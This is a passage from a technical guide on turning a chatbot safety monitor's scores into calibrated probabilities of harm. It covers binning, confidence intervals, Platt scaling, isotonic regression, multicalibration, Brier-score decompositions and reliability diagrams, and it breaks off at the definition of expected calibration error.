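A score exactly on an edge goes into the higher bin. The probability of harm for a new response is the failure rate of its bin, which is 55 per cent for a score of 0.85 and 15 per cent for a score of 0.7. Treating the score of 0.7 as a probability would overestimate the risk almost fivefold.

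The last column shows how far chance could have moved each failure rate. It uses the Wilson interval, which for *k* failures among *n* responses, with *p̂* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, runs between

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The simpler textbook interval, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), works badly for rare failures. With 1 failure in 100 responses, it runs from about −1 to 3 per cent, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.2 to 5.4 per cent.

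Each interval has about a 95 per cent chance of containing the true failure rate of its bin, but the chance that all five do is about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). An operator who needs all five to contain their true rates can use 99 per cent intervals, which raises that chance to about 95 per cent.

### Where to put the edges

The bins in the table have equal width. The usual alternative, bins with equal numbers of cases, avoids nearly empty bins but would work badly for this record. Five such bins would hold 2,000 responses each. The three lowest-scoring bins would contain only 30 failures in total, while the top bin would cover every score from 0.4 to 1 and contain 330 failures. Responses scoring 0.45 and 0.95 would then both get a probability of 16.5 per cent, although the first table gives 6 and 55 per cent.

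Most monitoring records probably have many low scores and few high ones. Unequal bins are a reasonable compromise, with more edges in the range where the operator has to decide something, such as whether to block a response. The operator should choose the edges from the scores alone or from an older record, because moving an edge until the failure rates look tidy fits the table to noise.

The number of bins involves a similar trade-off. With two bins divided at a score of 0.6, the failure rates are 1.4 per cent below and 27 per cent above. Both estimates are precise, but a response scoring 0.65 gets an estimate of 27 per cent when responses like it fail about 15 per cent of the time. With a hundred bins of width 0.01, the twenty bins between 0.4 and 0.6 would hold about 50 responses each. Even if the true failure rate were 6 per cent in all twenty, about one would have no failures by chance,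 and one or two would have failure rates of 12 per cent or more.

When records are short, small changes to the bins can greatly change the results. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) sorted one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, into 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the forecasts' apparent calibration differed drastically between the three. Equal-count bins can also be unstable, typically when many cases share the score at the boundary between two bins. This is likely with stated confidence, because a model may give the same round number repeatedly. A simple precaution is to rebuild the table with one more bin and one fewer, and check whether any decision changes.

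### Shrinking sparse bins

If the operator wants narrow bins, a prior can reduce the noise. A beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* acts like *a* + *b* extra cases, of which *a* were failures, so the estimate for a bin with *k* failures in *n* responses becomes (*k* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). To shrink estimates towards the base rate of 4 per cent with the weight of 50 cases, the operator sets *a* = 2 and *b* = 48. A bin with 6 failures in 50 responses then gets (6 + 2)/(50 + 50), or 8 per cent, instead of 12 per cent. A bin with no failures in 50 responses gets 2 per cent instead of 0.

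Shrinking towards the base rate works poorly at the top of the scale, however. A bin of width 0.01 near a score of 0.9 might hold 15 responses and 8 failures, a rate of 53 per cent, and the same prior would cut this to 10/65, or 15 per cent. Shrinking towards the rate of the wider bin that contains it would be better. With a prior mean of 55 per cent and the same weight, the estimate is 55 per cent. Bins with hundreds of cases do not need shrinking, since the base-rate prior would lower the top bin of the original table from 55 to 48 per cent without good reason.

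### Keeping training cases out of the table

Many indicators, such as probes, are trained on past outcomes, and the cases used to train an indicator should not also be used to fill the table. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can partly memorise its training cases and give high scores to nearly all the failures among them. If the table is filled with those cases, the top bin may show a failure rate of 95 per cent when new responses with the same scores fail 55 per cent of the time.

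The same applies to choices people make. An operator who tries twenty monitor prompts on the recorded outcomes and keeps the one that best distinguishes failures from other responses has in effect trained the monitor on those outcomes. Using separate data for training leaves fewer failures for the table, and failures are already scarce. If the operator had to train a probe on half of the 10,000 responses, only about 200 failures would remain for the table.

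### What the counts guarantee

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved how accurate such a table is for a record of a given size. Their procedure uses equal-count bins:

1. Sort the *n* scores in the record.
2. To make *B* bins, take *B* − 1 of the sorted scores, evenly spaced, as the edges.
3. Set aside the cases whose scores became edges.
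4. In each bin, average the outcomes of the remaining cases.

With probability at least 1 − α, the estimate in every bin then lies within

ε = √( ln(2*B*/α) / (2(⌊*n*/*B*⌋ − 1)) )

of that bin's true failure rate, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For *n* = 10,000, *B* = 5 and α = 0.1, this gives an error of at most 3.4 percentage points. Ten bins raise it to 5.1 points and twenty to 7.7. As rough guidance, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000.

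Gupta and Ramdas show that the procedure can safely use the same cases to place the edges and to estimate the failure rates, even though this seems to break the rule about separate data. This works because, once the edges are known, the cases between two of them behave like fresh independent draws from that range of scores. Earlier theory covered only a version that used half the record for the edges and half for the rates. For ten bins and 90 per cent confidence that a new response's estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the truth, the earlier theory required about 17,500 cases. The new theorem requires 1,500, or 2,900 if all ten bins must be that accurate at once. On a data set of credit card defaults, about 500 were enough in practice.

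The guarantee is less useful for rare failures, because an error of 3.4 points is large compared with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. The proof allows for the worst case, a bin where half the cases fail and the count varies most by chance. The Wilson intervals are much narrower at the bottom of the table because they use the observed rate, but they are approximations. An operator who needs a strict guarantee for one bin with fixed edges can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is slightly wider than Wilson's but also narrows when the failure rate is low.

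The theorem assumes that the recorded cases and the new case are independent draws from the same population. Some related methods need only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases, including the new one, is equally likely. Responses from the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the 300 responses in the top bin come from 60 conversations with 5 responses each, and the correlation between outcomes in the same conversation is 0.5. They then provide about as much information as 300/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent responses, and the interval widens from 49–61 to 45–64 per cent. Keeping one response per conversation would avoid the problem but discard most of the data.

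Binning requires no assumptions about what the indicator means. The score can be any function that assigns a number to a case. Even a meaningless score would produce an accurate table, with a failure rate close to the overall 4 per cent in every bin.

### Fitting a curve instead of counting

The main alternative to bins is a curve that converts every score into its own probability. Platt scaling uses the curve

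*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*))),

where *s* is the score. A program chooses *a* and *b* to minimise the log loss, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the curve gave to what actually happened. For the running example, treating every score as the midpoint of its bin, the best fit is *a* = 6.64 and *b* = −6.06.

| Monitor's score | Counted failure rate | Platt scaling at the midpoint |
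|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6% | 6.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 15% | 19.5% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 55% | 47.7% |

The curve fits well where most responses are, but the last two values fall outside the 95 per cent intervals. More data would not help, because no curve of this shape passes through all five rates.

Platt scaling needs few cases because it fits only two parameters. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that an AI agent's answer to a question was wrong, using a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For the three combinations of model and question set they tested, they had only 118, 103 and 123 examples for converting the classifier's output into probabilities. Five bins would have held 20 to 25 examples each, and 5 failures in 20 are compatible with any rate from 11 to 47 per cent. They instead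 fitted a two-parameter curve of Platt's type, requiring a positive slope to preserve the ranking of the answers and adding a small penalty on steep slopes. On 1,024 other questions per combination, the Brier scores were 0.153, 0.117 and 0.194, the lowest of the eight methods compared. All eight used the same kind of correction, so the comparison is evidence for the classifier, not the curve. It does show that about a hundred examples can be enough for a usable comparison of probabilities.

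Temperature scaling has a single parameter. It converts the score into log-odds, *z* = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), divides by a temperature *T*, and converts back:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)).

A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities towards one half, which suits a model that is overconfident in both directions, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from one half. Temperature scaling cannot correct the company's monitor, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and stays at 0.5 at any temperature, while responses with scores near 0.5 fail 6 per cent of the time. For rare failures, the correction needs at least an added constant, which makes it Platt scaling applied to log-odds.

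Isotonic regression assumes only that the failure rate never falls as the score rises. The standard method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, sorts the cases by score and starts with each as its own block, with a failure rate of 0 or 1. Wherever a block has a higher rate than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and averages their outcomes, until no such pair is left. If six cases in order have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth merge, and the probabilities become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The final blocks are the bins, so the algorithm sets both their number and their edges. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend it because it removes the arbitrary choice of bins that made their rain diagrams unstable.

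Isotonic regression gives a probability of exactly zero to every response that scores below the lowest-scoring failure, and if the highest-scoring response in the record is a failure, its block gets 100 per cent. It also merges a relation that rises and then falls into one flat block, whereas fixed bins would reveal it. When scores are continuous, its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times for fixed bins. On the credit card data, Gupta and Ramdas found that both isotonic regression and equal-width binning were accurate for most cases but did badly in their worst bins, which held few cases.

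### Why a curve is harder to verify

Suppose a curve gives 1,000 responses slightly different probabilities between 0.14 and 0.16, and 150 of them fail. If all the responses are in one bin, the average forecast matches the failure rate. But all the failures could be among the 500 responses with forecasts below 0.15, where the failure rate would be 30 per cent. Smaller bins would reveal this pattern but could miss a finer one. No number of bins can show that the forecasts are calibrated at every value, because almost every value occurs only once.

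Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning can hide a large calibration error. For any choice of bins, there are data on which a continuous forecast has a measured error of zero but a true error (the root mean square of the gap between forecast and failure rate) of at least 0.49. In these contrived data the failure rate jumps up and down between neighbouring scores, and it is hard to see why it would do so for a real monitor. But the effect also appears in ordinary data. When Kumar and colleagues applied Platt scaling to an image classifier, its measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer ones.

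A binned table avoids this problem because it uses only a few distinct probabilities. The company's table has five, and the operator can compare each with the failure rate among the new responses that received it. Each probability is an average for its bin, so this check works even if responses within the bin differ in risk.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) also concluded, in *Distribution-free binary classification*, that a correction method can be calibrated for every possible population, even with unlimited data, only if its possible outputs can be listed one by one. Binning meets this condition, but Platt and temperature scaling do not, because their outputs fill a continuous range. An operator who uses such a curve therefore has to assume that its shape is about right.

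Binning needs more data to provide this guarantee. To reach an error of ε with *B* bins, it needs a number of cases proportional to *B*/ε², while fitting a curve of the right shape needs a number proportional only to 1/ε². Kumar and colleagues propose a compromise that needs about *B* + 1/ε² cases. They fit a curve on one part of the record, use a second part to divide the curve's outputs into equal-count bins, and use a third to compute the average output in each bin, which becomes that bin's probability. With 100 bins, this method's calibration error was 35 per cent lower than that of ordinary binning on one set of images and five times lower on another.

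The averages still come from the curve, though, so any error in its shape affects them. In the running example, the top bin would get about 48 per cent instead of 55. The credit card experiment shows the same trade-off, since the compromise was among the best methods with 1,000 cases but simple counting was better with 7,000. The point at which counting becomes better will differ for other data, and where failures are rare it probably depends more on the number of failures than on the number of cases.

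### Groups hidden in a bin

Suppose 200 of the 300 responses in the company's top bin come from ordinary chats and 100 from tasks in which the chatbot works as an agent with access to files and email. Suppose also that 70 of the chat responses and 95 of the agent responses were harmful.

| Scores from 0.8 to 1 | Responses | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 200 | 70 | 35% | 29–42% |
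| Agent tasks | 100 | 95 | 95% | 89–98% |
| Both | 300 | 165 | 55% | 49–61% |

The 55 per cent figure is correct for the bin as a whole but wrong for each of the two groups in it. Checking the whole table would not reveal the errors, because they cancel. An operator who blocks responses with a risk above 50 per cent would block all 300, including 130 harmless chat responses.

Multicalibration rules this out for a chosen list of groups. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined it as calibration within every group on the list. Among the members of a group that receive probability *p*, a share *p* should fail. The groups may overlap, so a response can belong to both "agent tasks" and "medical questions". In practice the condition holds only approximately, and small groups get a looser tolerance because they have fewer past outcomes.

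A common way to achieve it is iterative grouped histogram binning:

1. Start with a table that has a limited number of distinct probabilities.
2. For every combination of a group and a probability, compare that probability with the group's observed failure rate.
3. Multiply the squared gap by the share of all cases that the combination covers, and pick the combination with the largest product.
4. Replace the probability for those cases with their observed failure rate.
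5. Repeat until the error in every group is within the tolerance.

In the top bin, the agent tasks make up 1 per cent of the record and have a gap of 0.40, which gives 0.01 × 0.40² = 0.0016. The chats make up 2 per cent and have a gap of 0.20, which gives 0.02 × 0.20² = 0.0008. The algorithm therefore moves the agent tasks from 55 to 95 per cent first, then the chats from 55 to 35 per cent. Each step lowers the mean squared error on the record by the product computed in step 3. If the list had contained only agent tasks, the chats would have stayed at 55 per cent, so it is sensible to include a group for all cases too.

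Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) applied this method in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* to predict whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were right. To get a starting score, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". They formed some groups by topic, using a program that clustered the questions Qwen3-8B was answering. They formed others from ten yes-or-no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or retracted an earlier claim, which another model, Gemma4-31B, answered without seeing whether Qwen3-8B's answer was right.

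Correcting by topic alone left errors like those in the company's top bin. Among computer-security questions with a corrected confidence between 70 and 80 per cent, accuracy was 50.0 per cent when the reasoning had seriously considered several answers and 90.6 per cent when it had not. Taken together, these questions looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1 per cent and an accuracy of 74.7 per cent. The two groups are small, at about 34 and 53 answers, but the difference between them is far too large to be chance within this one example.

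The next table gives Brier scores on questions not used for fitting. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests of academic subjects, and TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers. The second row is calculated from the published accuracies.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Always stating the accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
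| Binning without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both kinds of groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Binning without groups greatly improved on the uncorrected score, but on the two multiple-choice tests it was hardly better than a constant forecast. The uncorrected score contained little information on those tests, and most of the useful information came from the groups. The reasoning questions in effect added ten indicators, but their usefulness depended on which model answered them. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B answered them, the score on MMLU with both kinds of groups was 0.124, close to the 0.127 for topics alone. Simple text features, such as the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words like "perhaps", reached 0.118 without a labelling model.

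Adding the ten reasoning questions helped less when Fedorova and colleagues predicted which responses in the BeaverTails data set people had labelled unsafe. Topic groups alone gave a Brier score of 0.107, and adding the questions gave 0.106, a difference well within the statistical error. Adding five more questions written for safety, such as whether the reasoning described a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered the score to 0.102, but the calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.062 to 0.106. The ten general questions therefore seem more useful for predicting whether an answer is right than whether it is harmful.

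Corrections of this kind also depend on the cases used to fit them. The model answered 21 per cent of PopQA questions and 83 per cent of MMLU questions correctly. Binning fitted on PopQA and applied to MMLU had a Brier score of 0.439, much worse than the uncorrected score's 0.233.

### Combining indicators

An operator with several indicators could give every combination of values its own bin, but each added indicator multiplies the number of bins. Five ranges of the monitor's score, five ranges of a probe's score, two kinds of use and ten topics make 500 bins. With 10,000 responses, each bin would average 20 responses and fewer than one failure. The 300 responses with the highest monitor scores would be spread over 100 bins, an average of three per bin. In the study by Fedorova and colleagues, ten yes-or-no questions and 39 topics make nearly 40,000 possible combinations on MMLU, which had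 4,126 test questions. Even when they looked at one reasoning question at a time within each topic, they had to leave out combinations with fewer than 20 responses.

Multicalibration avoids most of this growth because it checks each group separately, so ten reasoning groups and 39 topics make 49 groups instead of 390 combinations. This guarantee is weaker, because probabilities that are calibrated for agent tasks and for medical questions can still be miscalibrated for medical questions in agent tasks, unless that combination is also checked as its own group.

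The operator can also merge the indicators into one score before binning, for example with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the indicators, with weights fitted to past cases, into a number between 0 and 1. Five bins of the merged score need no more data than five bins of the monitor's score. The guarantee of Gupta and Ramdas also covers a merged score, provided that the cases used to fit the weights stay out of the table. If agent tasks are riskier at every monitor score, the regression can give them a higher merged score, which would separate most of the 100 agent responses in the top bin from the 200 chats. The regression would not separate them reliably if the extra risk appeared only at high monitor scores, because a plain weighted sum adds the same amount for agent tasks at every monitor score. The operator would then have to add a term for the combination of the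 two indicators or keep a separate table for agents.

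## Checking the probabilities with scores and diagrams

The operator of the company's chatbot can now choose between a table of bin frequencies, a fitted curve and the monitor's raw scores. To compare them, the operator needs a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known.

### The Brier score and the log score

For *N* cases with forecasts *f*ᵢ and outcomes *y*ᵢ (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the Brier score is the mean squared difference:

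BS = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

The Brier score used here runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 and is half of Brier's original score. A response with a 0.15 forecast probability of harm adds 0.7225 to the sum of squared errors if it turns out harmful and 0.0225 if it does not.

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose a response fails with probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The expected score is

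*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. Stating 0.5 when the true probability is 0.3 therefore adds 0.04 to the score on average. Even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid the remainder, *p*(1 − *p*).

Some reasonable-looking measures lack this property. If the operator used the average absolute difference, the expected score would be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which is lowest at *q* = 0 whenever *p* is below one half. The best strategy for rare failures would then be to always state zero. The share of cases on the wrong side of 50 per cent is proper but, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note, not strictly proper. It gives forecasts of 1 per cent and 40 per cent the same score.

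The main alternative is the log score, or log loss, which is −ln *q* if the failure happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. Platt scaling minimises this score. Its expected value, −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), has the derivative (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* < *p* and positive when *q* > *p*. The expected score is therefore lowest only at *q* = *p*, so the log score is also strictly proper.

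The two scores differ mostly in how they treat confident mistakes, so the choice between them matters most for very rare events. If a response with a forecast of 0.001 turns out harmful, its Brier score is 0.998, hardly worse than the 0.980 for a forecast of 0.01, while its log score is 6.9 instead of 4.6. A forecast of exactly zero followed by a failure makes the log score infinite. One new failure in a bin with no recorded failures can therefore give a table an infinite log score, unless the operator has shrunk its estimates.

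### Murphy's decomposition

A forecast can get a poor Brier score because its probabilities are badly scaled or because it contains little information. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the score that separates the two causes.

Group the cases by forecast. Group *k* has *n*ₖ cases with the forecast *f*ₖ, a share *o*ₖ of them fails, and ō is the base rate. The algebra in the proof above gives an average score in the group of (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ). Averaged over all groups, this becomes

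BS = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ).

The second sum is the variance of the outcomes within groups. It equals the total variance, ō(1 − ō), minus the variance between groups, Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − ō)². Substituting this gives

BS = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

or, in Murphy's terms, reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the groups' failure rates differ from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no forecaster can change it.

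In the company's record of 10,000 responses, the uncertainty term is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. The next table shows the calculation of the other two terms, using the midpoint of each bin as the raw score.

| Monitor's score | Share of responses | Failure rate | Contribution to resolution | Raw score as forecast | Contribution to reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.00074 | 0.1 | 0.00542 |
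| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.01568 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.00004 | 0.5 | 0.01936 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00085 | 0.7 | 0.02117 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.00780 | 0.9 | 0.00368 |
| All | 1 | 0.04 | 0.00951 | | 0.06531 |

The top bin contains 3 per cent of the responses but provides 82 per cent of the resolution. If the operator forecasts each bin's own failure rate, the reliability term is zero and the Brier score is 0.0384 − 0.0095 = 0.0289. With the raw scores, the Brier score is 0.0653 − 0.0095 + 0.0384 = 0.0942.

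The Brier skill score compares these values with a constant forecast of the base rate, whose Brier score equals the uncertainty:

skill = 1 − BS/uncertainty = (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4% | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0 | 0.168 |
| Bin frequencies | 0 | 0.0095 | 0.0289 | 0.25 | 0.111 |
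| Platt scaling | 0.0003 | 0.0095 | 0.0292 | 0.24 | 0.112 |
| Raw scores | 0.0653 | 0.0095 | 0.0942 | −1.45 | 0.322 |

The raw scores, used as probabilities, are much worse than a constant forecast of 4 per cent for every response. But they rank the five bins in the same order as the bin frequencies do and have the same resolution. Recalibration removes all of the loss from miscalibration. It cannot raise the resolution, so some of the code-generation indicators described earlier had almost no skill even after recalibration.

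The table also shows that an average score can hide an error that changes a decision. The poor fit of Platt scaling at the top of the scale raises the Brier score by only 0.0003, but the curve gives the top bin a risk of 48 per cent instead of 55. An operator who blocks responses above a 50 per cent risk would therefore let the responses in that bin through.

Brier scores from records with different base rates are not comparable. The raw scores have a Brier score of 0.0942, which is lower than Claude Opus 4.6's 0.103 in Confidence Bench, but a constant forecast would have scored 0.0384 here and 0.182 in Confidence Bench. The skill score removes most of this problem.

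Dimitriadis and colleagues show the same pattern in real rain forecasts for Niamey. The European weather centre's forecasting system runs 52 simulations, and the share with rain serves as the probability of rain. Over 92 days in 2016, these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast and the 0.234 of a simple forecast based on past climate. But they had higher resolution than the climate-based forecast, 0.044 against 0.032. They scored worse because of their miscalibration of 0.066, which recalibration could have reduced.

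### When forecasts differ within a bin

Murphy's identity is exact only if all forecasts in a group are equal. With continuous forecasts, the operator has to sort them into bins and use the average forecast in each, so the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. In 2008, David Stephenson, Caio Coelho and Ian Jolliffe supplied two terms that make up the difference. The within-bin variance, which is added, is the average squared distance between a forecast and the mean forecast of its bin. The within-bin covariance, which is subtracted, is twice the average product of the forecast's and the outcome's distances from their bin means.

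Suppose a better forecaster assigns 0.35 to the 200 chat responses in the company's top bin and 0.95 to the 100 agent responses, matching each group's failure rate. The average forecast in the bin is still 0.55, so Murphy's three terms with five bins still give 0.0289 and do not reflect the improvement from separating the groups. Within the bin, the variance of the forecasts is (200 × 0.2² + 100 × 0.4²)/300 = 0.08 and the covariance term is 0.16. Adding the variance and subtracting the covariance term gives −0.08. The bin contains 3 per cent of all responses, so the true Brier score is 0.03 × 0.08 = 0.0024 lower, at 0.0265.

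The simplest method is to compute the Brier score directly from the individual forecasts and use the bins only to explain it. If the score obtained by combining the three terms differs noticeably from the direct score, variation among the forecasts within bins is affecting the decomposition.

### Zero reliability proves nothing on old cases

The bin frequencies automatically have a reliability of zero, because they are checked against the same record they were calculated from. Resolution is also overstated when measured on that record. If the operator sorted the 10,000 responses by a meaningless score into 1,000 bins of ten, chance differences between bins would produce an apparent skill of about 0.10. With one bin per response, the forecasts would equal the outcomes and the skill would be a perfect 1.

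To test the table, suppose the operator labels the next 2,000 responses and finds these counts:

| Forecast from the table | New responses | Failures | Observed rate | 95% range of failures if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,200 | 8 | 0.7% | 2–11 |
| 2% | 400 | 7 | 1.8% | 3–14 |
| 6% | 200 | 14 | 7% | 6–19 |
| 15% | 140 | 24 | 17% | 13–30 |
| 55% | 60 | 27 | 45% | 25–40 |

The Brier score on these responses is 0.0316, with a reliability of 0.0003 and a resolution of 0.0071, so the skill has dropped from 0.25 to 0.18. This drop is not a concern, because the Brier score of 2,000 such responses has a standard error of about 0.003, and the new score is less than one standard error above the old one. The observed rate in the top bin is 10 percentage points below the forecast, but 27 failures is still within the range expected from chance.

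### Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows the same comparison as a graph. Each bin becomes a point, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed failure rate on the vertical axis. The forecasts are calibrated if the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. For the monitor's raw scores, the points are (0.1, 0.005), (0.3, 0.02), (0.5, 0.06), (0.7, 0.15) and (0.9, 0.55), all well below the diagonal.

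| Shape of the points | What it means |
|---|---|
| All below the diagonal | The forecasts are too high |
| All above the diagonal | The forecasts are too low |
| Rising, but flatter than the diagonal and crossing it | High forecasts are too high and low ones too low (overconfidence) |
| Steeper than the diagonal and crossing it | The forecasts stay too close to the middle (underconfidence) |
| A horizontal line at the base rate | The forecasts contain no information about failures |
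| Falling as the forecast rises | The indicator works in reverse, at least over that range |

Some versions add a horizontal line at the base rate and another line halfway between it and the diagonal. *RelDiag*, software from the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), draws this version, called an attributes diagram. A bin adds to the skill score if its point is vertically closer to the diagonal than to the base-rate line, because it then adds more to the resolution term than to the reliability term. Of the five raw-score points, only the top one passes this test.

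The points on the diagram do not show how many cases each one represents. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibrate* that two diagrams can look identical while their overall calibration errors differ greatly, because the forecasts are distributed differently. The usual remedies are a histogram under the diagram or larger dots for bins with more cases. Xenopoulos and colleagues also give an example in which bins with equal numbers of cases make a model look well calibrated, while equal-width bins reveal errors between 0.5 and 0.9.

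Rare failures are also hard to read on the diagram because their points crowd into one corner. Four of the five points for the company's table lie at or below 0.15. On ordinary axes, a bin with a forecast of 0.5 per cent and an observed rate of 2 per cent would appear to lie on the diagonal, although the observed rate is four times the forecast. Logarithmic axes make such an error visible.

Even calibrated forecasts produce points off the diagonal, so a reader needs to know how large a deviation chance would cause. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars for this purpose. The basic procedure is simple:

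1. Assume that every forecast is the true probability.
2. Draw a random outcome for each case with that probability.
3. Compute the failure rate in each bin.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
5. For each bin, draw a bar covering the middle 95 per cent of the simulated rates.

For the table's five forecasts, the binomial distribution gives the bars without simulation. The last column of the table of new responses lists these bars as counts. The bar for the top bin runs from 25 to 40 failures in 60, or 42 to 67 per cent. If the operator had checked 600 responses in that bin and again found 45 per cent harmful, the point would lie far outside the narrower bar.

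A consistency bar surrounds the diagonal and shows where the point should fall if the forecasts are calibrated, whereas a confidence interval surrounds the observed rate and shows which true rates are compatible with it. The earlier cautions about correlated responses and about reading five intervals at once apply to both.

### Diagrams without chosen bins

Two methods avoid the arbitrary choice of bins that made the Niamey diagrams unstable.

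Dimitriadis and colleagues apply isotonic regression to the forecasts and outcomes, and plot the resulting probability against the original forecast in what they call a CORP diagram. Each block of merged cases appears as a flat stretch of the curve. For the 52 simulations, one stretch covered forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52, where it rained 12.5 per cent of the time, and another covered 21/52 to 42/52, where it rained 48.1 per cent of the time. The analyst doesn't choose bin edges, so two analysts with the same record will draw the same diagram.

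The method also gives a decomposition that is exact for any forecasts and any proper score. It needs three average scores: that of the original forecasts (*S*), that of the forecasts after isotonic regression (*S*′), and that of a constant forecast of the base rate (*S*₀). Miscalibration is *S* − *S*′, discrimination is *S*₀ − *S*′, and

*S* = (*S* − *S*′) − (*S*₀ − *S*′) + *S*₀.

Miscalibration and discrimination are never negative. For the Brier score, they equal Murphy's reliability and resolution when there are only a few distinct forecasts and the failure rate never falls as the forecast rises. The company's five raw scores meet these conditions, so their miscalibration is again 0.0653.

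In simulations with between 128 and 8,192 cases, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the CORP curve was usually closer to the true failure rates than binned estimates were. Binning with very few bins was slightly better when the true relation was nearly flat. This could matter for weak indicators, where the failure rate hardly changes with the score. The miscalibration term is also less reliable in small samples. Isotonic regression is fitted to the same cases it is used to assess, so even a calibrated forecaster will nearly always get a value above zero by chance.

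Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving average. At each forecast value *t*, the curve shows a weighted average of all outcomes,

μ(*t*) = Σ *K*(*t*, *f*ᵢ) *y*ᵢ / Σ *K*(*t*, *f*ᵢ),

where the weight *K* is largest for forecasts close to *t* and falls off as a bell curve. Near 0 and 1, the method reflects the bell curve back into the range, because the average would otherwise be biased there. Unlike isotonic regression, it does not assume that the failure rate rises with the forecast, so it can show a relation that reverses.

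A wide bell curve could hide errors, just as wide bins do. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the rule that the method uses to set the width automatically. The width must equal the calibration error calculated with that width, and a search by repeated halving finds this value. The resulting error, called SmoothECE, averages the smoothed differences between outcome and forecast.

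Nakkiran and colleagues used smoothed diagrams to compare language models' accuracy with the sampled-answer shares described earlier, and added a histogram of the shares. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) compared a smoothed and a binned diagram of the same probabilities and found that they mostly agreed. A drawback of smoothing for the company's chatbot is that a bell curve with a width of 0.05 would average together responses with risks of 0.5 per cent and 6 per cent. The operator could smooth the log-odds of the forecasts instead, or keep bins for low forecasts.

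No calibration curve measures how useful the forecasts are. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises SmoothECE diagrams for leaving out sharpness, which measures how informative the forecasts are. In that paper, choosing between binning and isotonic regression for image classifiers was much harder without sharpness. Printing the resolution or the skill score beside the curve would add this information.

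### The expected calibration error and its faults

The expected calibration error summarises a binned diagram in one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ|,

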